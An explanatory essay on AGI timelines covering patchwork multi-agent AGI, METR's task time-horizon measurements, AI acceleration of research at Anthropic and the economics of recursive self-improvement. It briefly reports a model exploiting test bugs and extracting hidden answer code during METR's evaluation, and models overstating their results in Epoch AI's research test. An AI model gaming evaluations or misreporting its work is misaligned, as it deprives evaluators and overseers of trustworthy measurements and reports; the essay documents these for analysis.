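In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to today's agents. They think AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, each below human level overall but with different skills and tools. One reason is that the most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses have an incentive to use cheaper specialists and a program that sends each task to the right one. Shared communication standards make it easier for those agents to find one another and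 pass on work.

Their example is a financial report that none of four agents could produce alone. Agent A plans the work and delegates the search for market news and company filings to agent B, which can search the web. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts the revenue and profit figures. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trend, and agent A then combines everything into a summary.

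A developer could instead give all those tools to one agent. Networks have a clearer advantage when there is too much material for one agent to consider at once. Suppose an auditor has to compare 400 filings of 100,000 tokens each, or 40 million tokens in total, using a model that can take in one million. A network could assign one agent to each filing, and if each wrote a 1,000-token summary, a coordinator could read all 400 together. A single agent could read the filings in turn and keep notes, but it would take far longer. Both methods would lose any detail left out of the summaries or notes.

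The patchwork idea also depends on the agents having different weaknesses. An agent that is good at arithmetic can make up for one that isn't, but a network can't easily make up for an ability that all its members lack. Many agents run on copies of the same few models, so they often share weaknesses. Tomašev and colleagues note that copies may be easier to coordinate, but they are also more likely to make the same mistake and less likely to notice it.

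A patchwork AGI might have no clear arrival date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can, across a wide enough range of subjects. That ability could build up gradually, or a better coordinating program could suddenly get much more out of existing agents. High costs of connecting agents could delay it. The network might hire people for physical or specialised jobs. Tomašev and colleagues would count that as AGI in a weaker sense if the agents still set the goals. Metaculus's "general AI" question requires a single system, so it could stay open even after such a network existed.

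### Do teams of agents beat single agents?

Tomašev and colleagues argue for the patchwork hypothesis but don't test it. Experiments from 2025 suggest that whether several agents outperform one depends on the task. That June, Anthropic reported that a lead agent directing several others scored 90% higher than a single agent on its internal research test. But the team also processed nearly four times as much text. On a separate web-search test, the amount of text processed explained about 80% of the variation in scores, so much of the team's advantage may have come from extra test-time compute rather than cooperation.

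In December 2025, Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT compared single AI agents with teams of agents, giving both the same tools and token budget. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every type of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Mistakes compound over the steps of any long task, and each handoff between agents adds more chances to make them.

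Kim and colleagues also found that teams helped less when the single agent was better, and tended to stop helping once it could do about 45% of the tasks alone. The models they tested are now out of date, so the threshold may have changed. If the pattern still holds, a network's lead over its best member will shrink as models improve, so a network is less likely to reach AGI long before a single model does.

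Whether AGI will be "a single system" depends partly on what counts as one. An agent product may already combine a model, some tools and several sub-agents, yet its users think of it as one system. A more substantial claim is that networks of AI systems will become generally capable well before any individual model does. The evidence for this is strongest for work that can be split into independent parts, but many jobs can't be split that way.

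### Why AIXI and the Gödel machine are not practical routes

In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal general intelligence. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore gets 1,024 times the weight, so AIXI favours simple explanations. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all the programs. No computer can do this calculation, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can determine which will ever finish running. Hutter also described a version that limits the programs' length and running time, but the work for each decision roughly doubles with every bit added to the maximum length.

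Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change will increase its expected reward. Someone could build one, but it would rarely find a change that it could prove useful in advance. Even a good new training method doesn't come with a proof that it will work. In 2025 researchers built a "Darwin Gödel Machine", which let a coding agent edit its own program and tested each new version on programming problems instead of requiring a proof. The agent's score on one benchmark rose from 20% to 50%. Using tests made self-modification practical, but removed the guarantee that each change would be an improvement.

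## What does the growing length of tasks AI can finish say about the date?

The best-known evidence for an early date is a chart by the research group METR that plots each new model by the length of the software tasks it can complete. On a logarithmic scale, the points have followed a fairly straight line since 2019. If the line continues, models will be able to complete month-long tasks in 2027 or 2028. The upward trend has held up well under criticism, and many people conclude from it that AGI is a few years away. To get from the trend to a date for AGI, they also have to assume that other kinds of work follow the same trend and that some particular length of task amounts to AGI.

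### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. It pays skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can, and uses the average of the successful times as the length of each task. (The average is a geometric mean, which limits the effect of one very slow attempt.) An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The formula in METR (2026) is equivalent to:

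odds of success = (h/t)^β

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, t is how long the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the odds are 4 to 1. METR's central estimates for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview are 17.4 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.8. With that β, the model would complete 91% of one-hour tasks and 14% of tasks that take a person a month.

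A 17-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 17 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, so a model can be reliable on some tasks of that length and fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR leaves out long jobs that split easily into pieces, so it counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

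### The record so far

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The best models at the time had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its test set from 170 to 228 tasks. On the new set, the length of tasks AI can finish still doubled every seven months since 2019, but the doubling time was 4.3 months since 2023 and just under three since 2024. The change in tasks explains some of the faster growth, because the old set gave a doubling time of 5.4 months since 2023. The new set raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and cut an early GPT-4 version's by 57%, which made growth between the two models look faster.

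METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The table gives METR's later estimates on the larger set, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
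| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours | 3.1 hours |

### Can the test still measure the best models?

By the spring of 2026, METR was running out of hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and none took over 30. METR therefore reported the Mythos result as "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above that were unreliable.

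Cheating made horizons even harder to measure. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR threw those attempts out, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

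METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

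METR has caught up for now, but each extension will be harder than the last. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that even the incomplete set of human times for the older tasks took several researcher-years to collect. To time people on month-long tasks, METR would have to pay each of them for a month, and some would fail.

### From 16 hours to a working month

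A working month is about 167 hours, so going from a 16-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes about 3.4 doublings. That would take about 15 months if the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, or about 24 months if it doubles every seven. Counting from the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, AI would reach a one-month horizon between July 2027 and April 2028.

The November result, a working week of 40 hours, roughly fits these rates. Seven months of growth from April would give a horizon of 32 hours at the slower rate and 49 at the faster one. This is only a loose check, because METR changed the tasks in the meantime.

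Because the horizon doubles every few months, even a large error in the estimate for Mythos shifts the date by only a few months. If its true horizon was 8.5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, AI would reach month-long tasks in 18 months at the faster rate instead of 15. If it was 55 hours, reaching them would take 7 months. An error in the doubling time matters more, especially for distant targets.

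### What if the trend bends?

The table shows how long AI would need to reach three horizons if each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, or 10% more. Both cases start from a 16-hour horizon and a first doubling of 4.3 months.

| Horizon | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Constant 4.3 months | Each doubling takes 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 13 months | 15 months | 16 months |
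| One working year | 22 months | 30 months | 41 months |
| 125 working years | 33 months | 60 months | 119 months |

A slight bend in the trend hardly changes the date when AI can finish a month-long task, but it moves the date for a 125-year task by several years. In the left-hand column, the waits for all future doublings add up to 43 months, after which the horizon would be infinite.

We can't tell from past data whether growth in the length of tasks AI can finish will stay steady, speed up or level off. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four shapes of curve to METR's results up to GPT-5.2, and they matched the data about equally well. Steady exponential growth reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 and a 125-year horizon in July 2032. An accelerating curve reached one month in November 2027 and 125 years in December 2029. A curve that levels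 off almost never reached one month. The one-month dates now look late, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the two strongest models in the table released after GPT-5.2, were above the trend.

There are reasons to expect growth to either speed up or slow down. People can keep working on a project for years, so an AI that matched them at everything should have no limit on the length of its tasks. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point before AGI. AI may also be speeding up its own development, as METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic suggests. However, Ord expects reinforcement learning, which drove much of the recent growth, to become too expensive to keep scaling at the same rate.

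Forecasts that use time horizons depend heavily on how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is assumed to be than the last. METR (2026) points out that changing this one number in the AI Futures Project's model can move the predicted arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

### Has progress already sped up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this in April on four measures: METR's 50% horizon; the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score; a combination of several mathematics tests; and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

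Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well they predicted the later results. The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best overall fit used two straight lines, one for ordinary language models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast. For METR's horizon, Epoch used the logarithm, so a straight line means steady doubling. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused on those conditions in training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed a change.

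These results make the faster doubling rate more believable, because it doesn't rest on METR's tasks alone. They are weaker support for growth that keeps accelerating. The two lines look like a single step up in speed, which a change from ordinary models to reasoning models would produce. But several continuously accelerating curves also fitted well, so Epoch could not determine the growth rate. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

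### How solid are the numbers?

The horizons for individual models are uncertain. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. A model's horizon can also fall when its results improve. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, though it had failed some, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Those failures had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Using only the tasks that METR had kept private cut the same model's horizon to about 7 hours.

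In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) measured how much errors in those times could matter. A plausible systematic error changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because a mistake that makes every task look twice as long raises the whole line without making it steeper. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave harder tasks to better programmers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

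### From tidy software tasks to ordinary work

A more serious objection is that the chart covers mostly software. Marcus points out that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do most things a person can do in 16 hours. METR applied the same method to other fields and found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. It also found similar exponential growth, which is the best reply to the objection. If the growth rates are the same, that gap is a delay of about two to four years. But each field would have to keep improving at that pace, and a field where nobody can check answers automatically might not.

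Like most benchmarks, METR's tasks are also tidier than real work, even in software. They require no knowledge of a particular company's code, and mistakes along the way rarely have consequences. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work, and the horizons are far shorter than METR's chart suggests. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart predict horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Some of the gap arises because METR times its tasks with people who are new to the code, and an expert who knows it well might need a tenth of the time.

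Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart would predict. But agents improved quickly on longer tasks. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that their success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. This means the length of task they could finish at the same success rate more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend.

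Both findings can be true if agents are getting better at long tasks but still fail too many short ones to reach 80%. The November edition describes the tasks as ones agents completed on their own. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also counted as successes tasks in which people had stepped in at least once, and these made up more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

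### Is 50% success too low a bar?

A 50% success rate would be too low for an employee, and a METR author says that some work needs a rate above 98% before it is worth automating. At 80% success, Mythos Preview's horizon is 3.1 hours, which is 5.8 doublings short of a month. That moves the one-month date to spring 2028 at the faster rate and to the second half of 2029 at the slower one.

The 80% figure is less certain than it looks, because METR reads it off the same fitted curve. For one model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, METR's method gave 42 minutes. The reanalysis that fitted four curves gave about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty, but 5 minutes for a task picked at random, because a few very hard tasks lower the average. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the figure should describe a randomly picked task, but got about twice METR's figure using a different statistical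 model.

METR estimates that it would need around 300 very different tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon, and almost none of them could contain errors. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would appear to fall short of 99%. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have risen at similar rates, METR expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar too, but it can't yet check.

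### Which horizon would count as AGI?

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argues that people misread the 2025 paper as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, when it says little about AGI. The paper extrapolated to a one-month horizon but didn't equate that with AGI. The four-curve analysis uses a 125-year horizon as a possible bar for the AI Futures Project's automated coder. If the horizon keeps doubling every 4.3 months, it would reach 125 years almost four years after it reaches one month.

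One way to avoid choosing a threshold is to compare AI with people directly. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so human level could be the task length at which the success rates of AI and people cross. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses this method with METR's existing human data, and the figure in its title is the result for Claude Opus 4.5. A test in the post's discussion assumed that better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, which cut the horizon to 35.9 minutes. The estimated date of human-level performance moved only from early to late 2026, but this is human level only on METR's software tasks, which is much less than AGI.

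METR has also tried measuring AI ability in money instead of time. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget up to which an AI makes better progress than a human would for the same cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Human experts needed about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, so the best model stopped being better value than a human at about the cost of one or two such improvements.

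Some work may not fit on the chart. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. A trend can't be extrapolated from a success rate of zero. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models could start to succeed at such work within a year, as they did in research mathematics, but the growth in their time horizon on software tasks doesn't show when.

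## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

Time horizons measure what a model can finish alone in a test, but the date of AGI depends more on how much faster an AI company moves when its researchers use the model all day. METR has the best public estimate of this, which led the AI Futures Project to move its forecast to 2027. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Anthropic's staff say AI has raised their own output by far more than that, but people have a poor record of judging how much AI helps them. Even a true gain in individual output can add much less to a company's overall progress.

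### Developers who were slower and felt faster

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the study's summary. The programmers completed 246 tasks in large, established projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

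The tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers 38%.

A developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, so can't know how long it would have taken the other way. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the difference across many tasks. METR examined 20 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown, such as the projects' size and quality standards. It couldn't rule out that the experiment's design contributed, but the slowdown persisted across its analyses. The trial was still a hard test for AI, because these developers knew their code extremely well and had less to gain from help than newcomers.

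METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer trust the data. More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial will underestimate how much AI helps. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up. And some developers now ran several agents at once, so it was unclear how much of their time to count towards each task.

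No trial of the same quality therefore covers current tools. The 2025 result is a bad guide to them because the Claude models that the developers mostly used had 50% time horizons of under an hour, while recent models can finish tasks that take people a working week. The result is still useful for showing a 39-point gap between the effect the developers believed AI had on their speed and the measured effect.

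That gap matters when interpreting later surveys. In one that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth doing before. For example, someone who makes six charts in the time one used to take has not produced six times as much value. Respondents also recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, in the middle of METR's first trial. This doesn't contradict the trial, which studied different people doing different work, but METR itself tentatively doubted the size of the reported gains.

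### Eight times the code

AI companies' own records measure staff output better than surveys do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because the figure counts lines of code without measuring their quality.

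Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's total output. This relies on standard economic assumptions and on the new code being as good as the old and no wordier. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality may not hold, since METR's *Notes* include a study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed automatic tests. But Anthropic counted only code it had accepted, which should exclude the worst of it.

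Bigger claims have drawn more skepticism. An Anthropic staff survey suggested that Claude Mythos Preview had made people four times as productive. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argued in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose its AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood thought this very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, another outside assessment from about the same time, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

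Asking people what they would give up may produce more sober answers than asking how fast they feel they are working. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, the agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7, which is a substantial gain but far less than a factor of four or eight.

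### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All of these figures measure people's output. To find out whether the models themselves were improving faster, METR spent from 12 August to 29 October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 staff and studied records of training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, but did not test those models itself.

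METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 shortly before METR's, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

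The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it covers only the error in each model's score. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gives an estimate of 1.4. That could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

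It also matters whether Anthropic moved onto a steeper path or made one large jump, because progress would return to its old speed after a single jump. The unreleased models make a steeper path look more likely. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also matches the points quite well.

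METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Some members disagreed.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

A company can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. Hiring is a more likely cause, and one Anthropic researcher called it probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. The 80% is a guess by people who saw the evidence,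 and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

AI could speed up research without doing it by itself. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each would take a day or two to program, and that they try many more ideas now that AI writes the code. METR heard that most of the acceleration comes from this kind of help, and that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it could soon.

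Anthropic staff put the effect on their own work much higher. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, their average estimate in informal Slack polls was that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly, by clicking an emoji, and were judging their own work rather than the company's progress. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

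### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence was ambiguous, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

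METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising the redactions. Anyone who relies on the estimate is therefore trusting METR's judgement on the points that matter most, though none of this is a reason to think the estimate is biased in a particular direction.

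Anthropic's public statements have been a little more cautious than its private ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). Brinsa writes that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. Using numbers from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic decided that its next model, Mythos 5.2, had not triggered its threshold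 for automated research either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that nobody could be confident of that after reading METR's report.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction even if METR read the hidden evidence correctly. It may be too high because the index consists of tasks that are easy to verify, or because Anthropic progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many of the index's benchmarks, which leaves less room to measure further improvement.

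People who followed the field closely had expected less. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team did not anticipate a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These outsiders underestimated how much AI was helping a whole company, whereas the developers a year earlier, in 2025, had thought it was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

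### How twelvefold output can go with a doubled pace

If the Slack polls were right, twelve times the output per person could still mean only twice the progress, because research needs more than labour. Suppose an experiment needs two days of programming, five days of running on the company's chips and one day of analysis. If AI makes the human work 12 times faster, programming and analysis take a quarter of a day instead of three days. The whole experiment then takes 5.25 days instead of eight, which is only about 1.5 times as fast.

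A team could use the time it saved to prepare more experiments, but it would have to run them on the same chips. The ideas behind the extra experiments would also tend to be worse, because researchers were already trying the most promising ones when each took days to program.

Economists often describe diminishing returns like these with a power law:

pace of progress = L^0.3

L is the company's effective labour as a multiple of what it would have without AI. Everything else, including compute, stays on its previous path. Each doubling of labour then raises the pace by only 23%, so doubling the pace takes about ten times the labour. With L at 12, the pace is 12^0.3, or about 2.1 times what it was.

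The exponent of 0.3 is only an illustration. The table shows how much the result depends on it, treating the fourfold gain from the Mythos survey, the eightfold increase in code and the twelvefold gain from the Slack polls as if each were a true increase in labour.

| Increase in labour | Pace if the exponent is 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 8 times | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
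| 12 times | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

So a large gain in individual output can go with a modest gain in overall progress, but the sums don't show that this happened at Anthropic. If the polls were badly inflated and the real gain in labour was threefold, an exponent of 0.63 would produce the same doubled pace. Making staff twice as productive again would then add 55% to the pace, compared with 23% if the exponent were 0.3. Telling the two explanations apart would require measuring labour properly, and METR's attempt to do that with developers stopped working once the developers refused to give up their tools.

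### Good at choosing experiments, poor at inventing methods

Three tests from 2026 looked at how well AI does parts of the research itself. Their results seem to conflict.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can decide which experiments are worth running. On eight open-ended AI research problems, each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran all the experiments so that differences in programming skill wouldn't affect the score. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 recruited experts. The best models' efficiency on this test had been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

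Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested models on a harder goal, inventing a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models came closer to matching the human method, but they already knew about it from their training.

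In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from projects whose human authors had not yet published their answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves. The original authors judged the results and rejected both.

Choosing experiments and inventing a method are different problems. Once someone has posed a question, a good experimenter picks the test that will rule out the most possible answers, then uses the result to pick the next one. If an expert needs 23 runs to find which of several known techniques works best, and a model needs ten, the model saves 13 runs. But testing known techniques more efficiently won't help either of them find a better one that nobody has thought of.

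The difficulty of grading invention doesn't fully explain the difference, because Epoch AI could measure how much each new method helped. Models do extremely well on some research tasks with a clear score. Tom's Hardware reports that on Anthropic's test of making a piece of training code run faster, the speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. On this test, a model can make small improvements one at a time and see the program speed up after each, whereas a new training method may show little benefit until several of its parts are in place.

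The two tests also used different human standards. TasteVal compared models with experts who were given the same problems, while Epoch AI compared them with a method it knew had worked. For each successful method, other people have usually tried many that failed, so most human researchers given the same task and budget might also have fallen well short. Both tests are small, with eight problems in TasteVal and a single method in Epoch AI's test, so neither gives a reliable figure for research in general.

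OpenAI's internal records show similarly uneven results in more routine work. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users. Such agents can help a company a lot while people still choose the direction and step in when the work goes wrong, which fits what METR heard at Anthropic.

TasteVal may matter more for the pace of progress than the twelvefold figure, because better experiments save compute, which is in short supply once programming is faster. If the exponent on labour is 0.3, a common assumption would give compute the remaining 0.7. Getting 2.3 times as much out of every chip would then multiply the pace by 2.3^0.7, or about 1.8, before counting any gain in labour. For that to happen, TasteVal's result would have to hold across everything a company does and against its own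 researchers, who, unlike the experts TasteVal recruited, have spent years learning what works on the company's models.

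## Would automated AI research make progress run away?

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that if a machine were far more intelligent than any person, it could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In the version people debate now, AI would only have to master AI research. It would then improve itself until it could do every other job, within months or a few years.

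If that is right, the date of AGI depends mostly on when AI can do AI research without people, and AI's current weaknesses in law or accountancy hardly matter. But for the claim to hold, automated research would have to keep getting faster instead of running short of good ideas, and the resulting improvements would have to extend to work that has little to do with AI research.

### The feedback loop as a formula

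Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion doesn't follow just because machines can improve machines, since each improvement may make the next one harder to find. They start from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is:

growth rate of A = c × L^p / A^q

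A is software quality, or how much the software can do with a given amount of compute. L is the amount of research labour, and c sets the starting pace. The exponent p is the return to labour. If p is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 52% faster rather than twice as fast, partly because people duplicate one another's work. The exponent q measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If q is 0.5, each doubling of software quality cuts the growth rate by 29% for the same number of researchers.

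While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L doubles whenever A does. Replacing L with A in the formula gives a growth rate proportional to A^(p − q). Progress therefore speeds up if p is greater than q and slows down if p is smaller.

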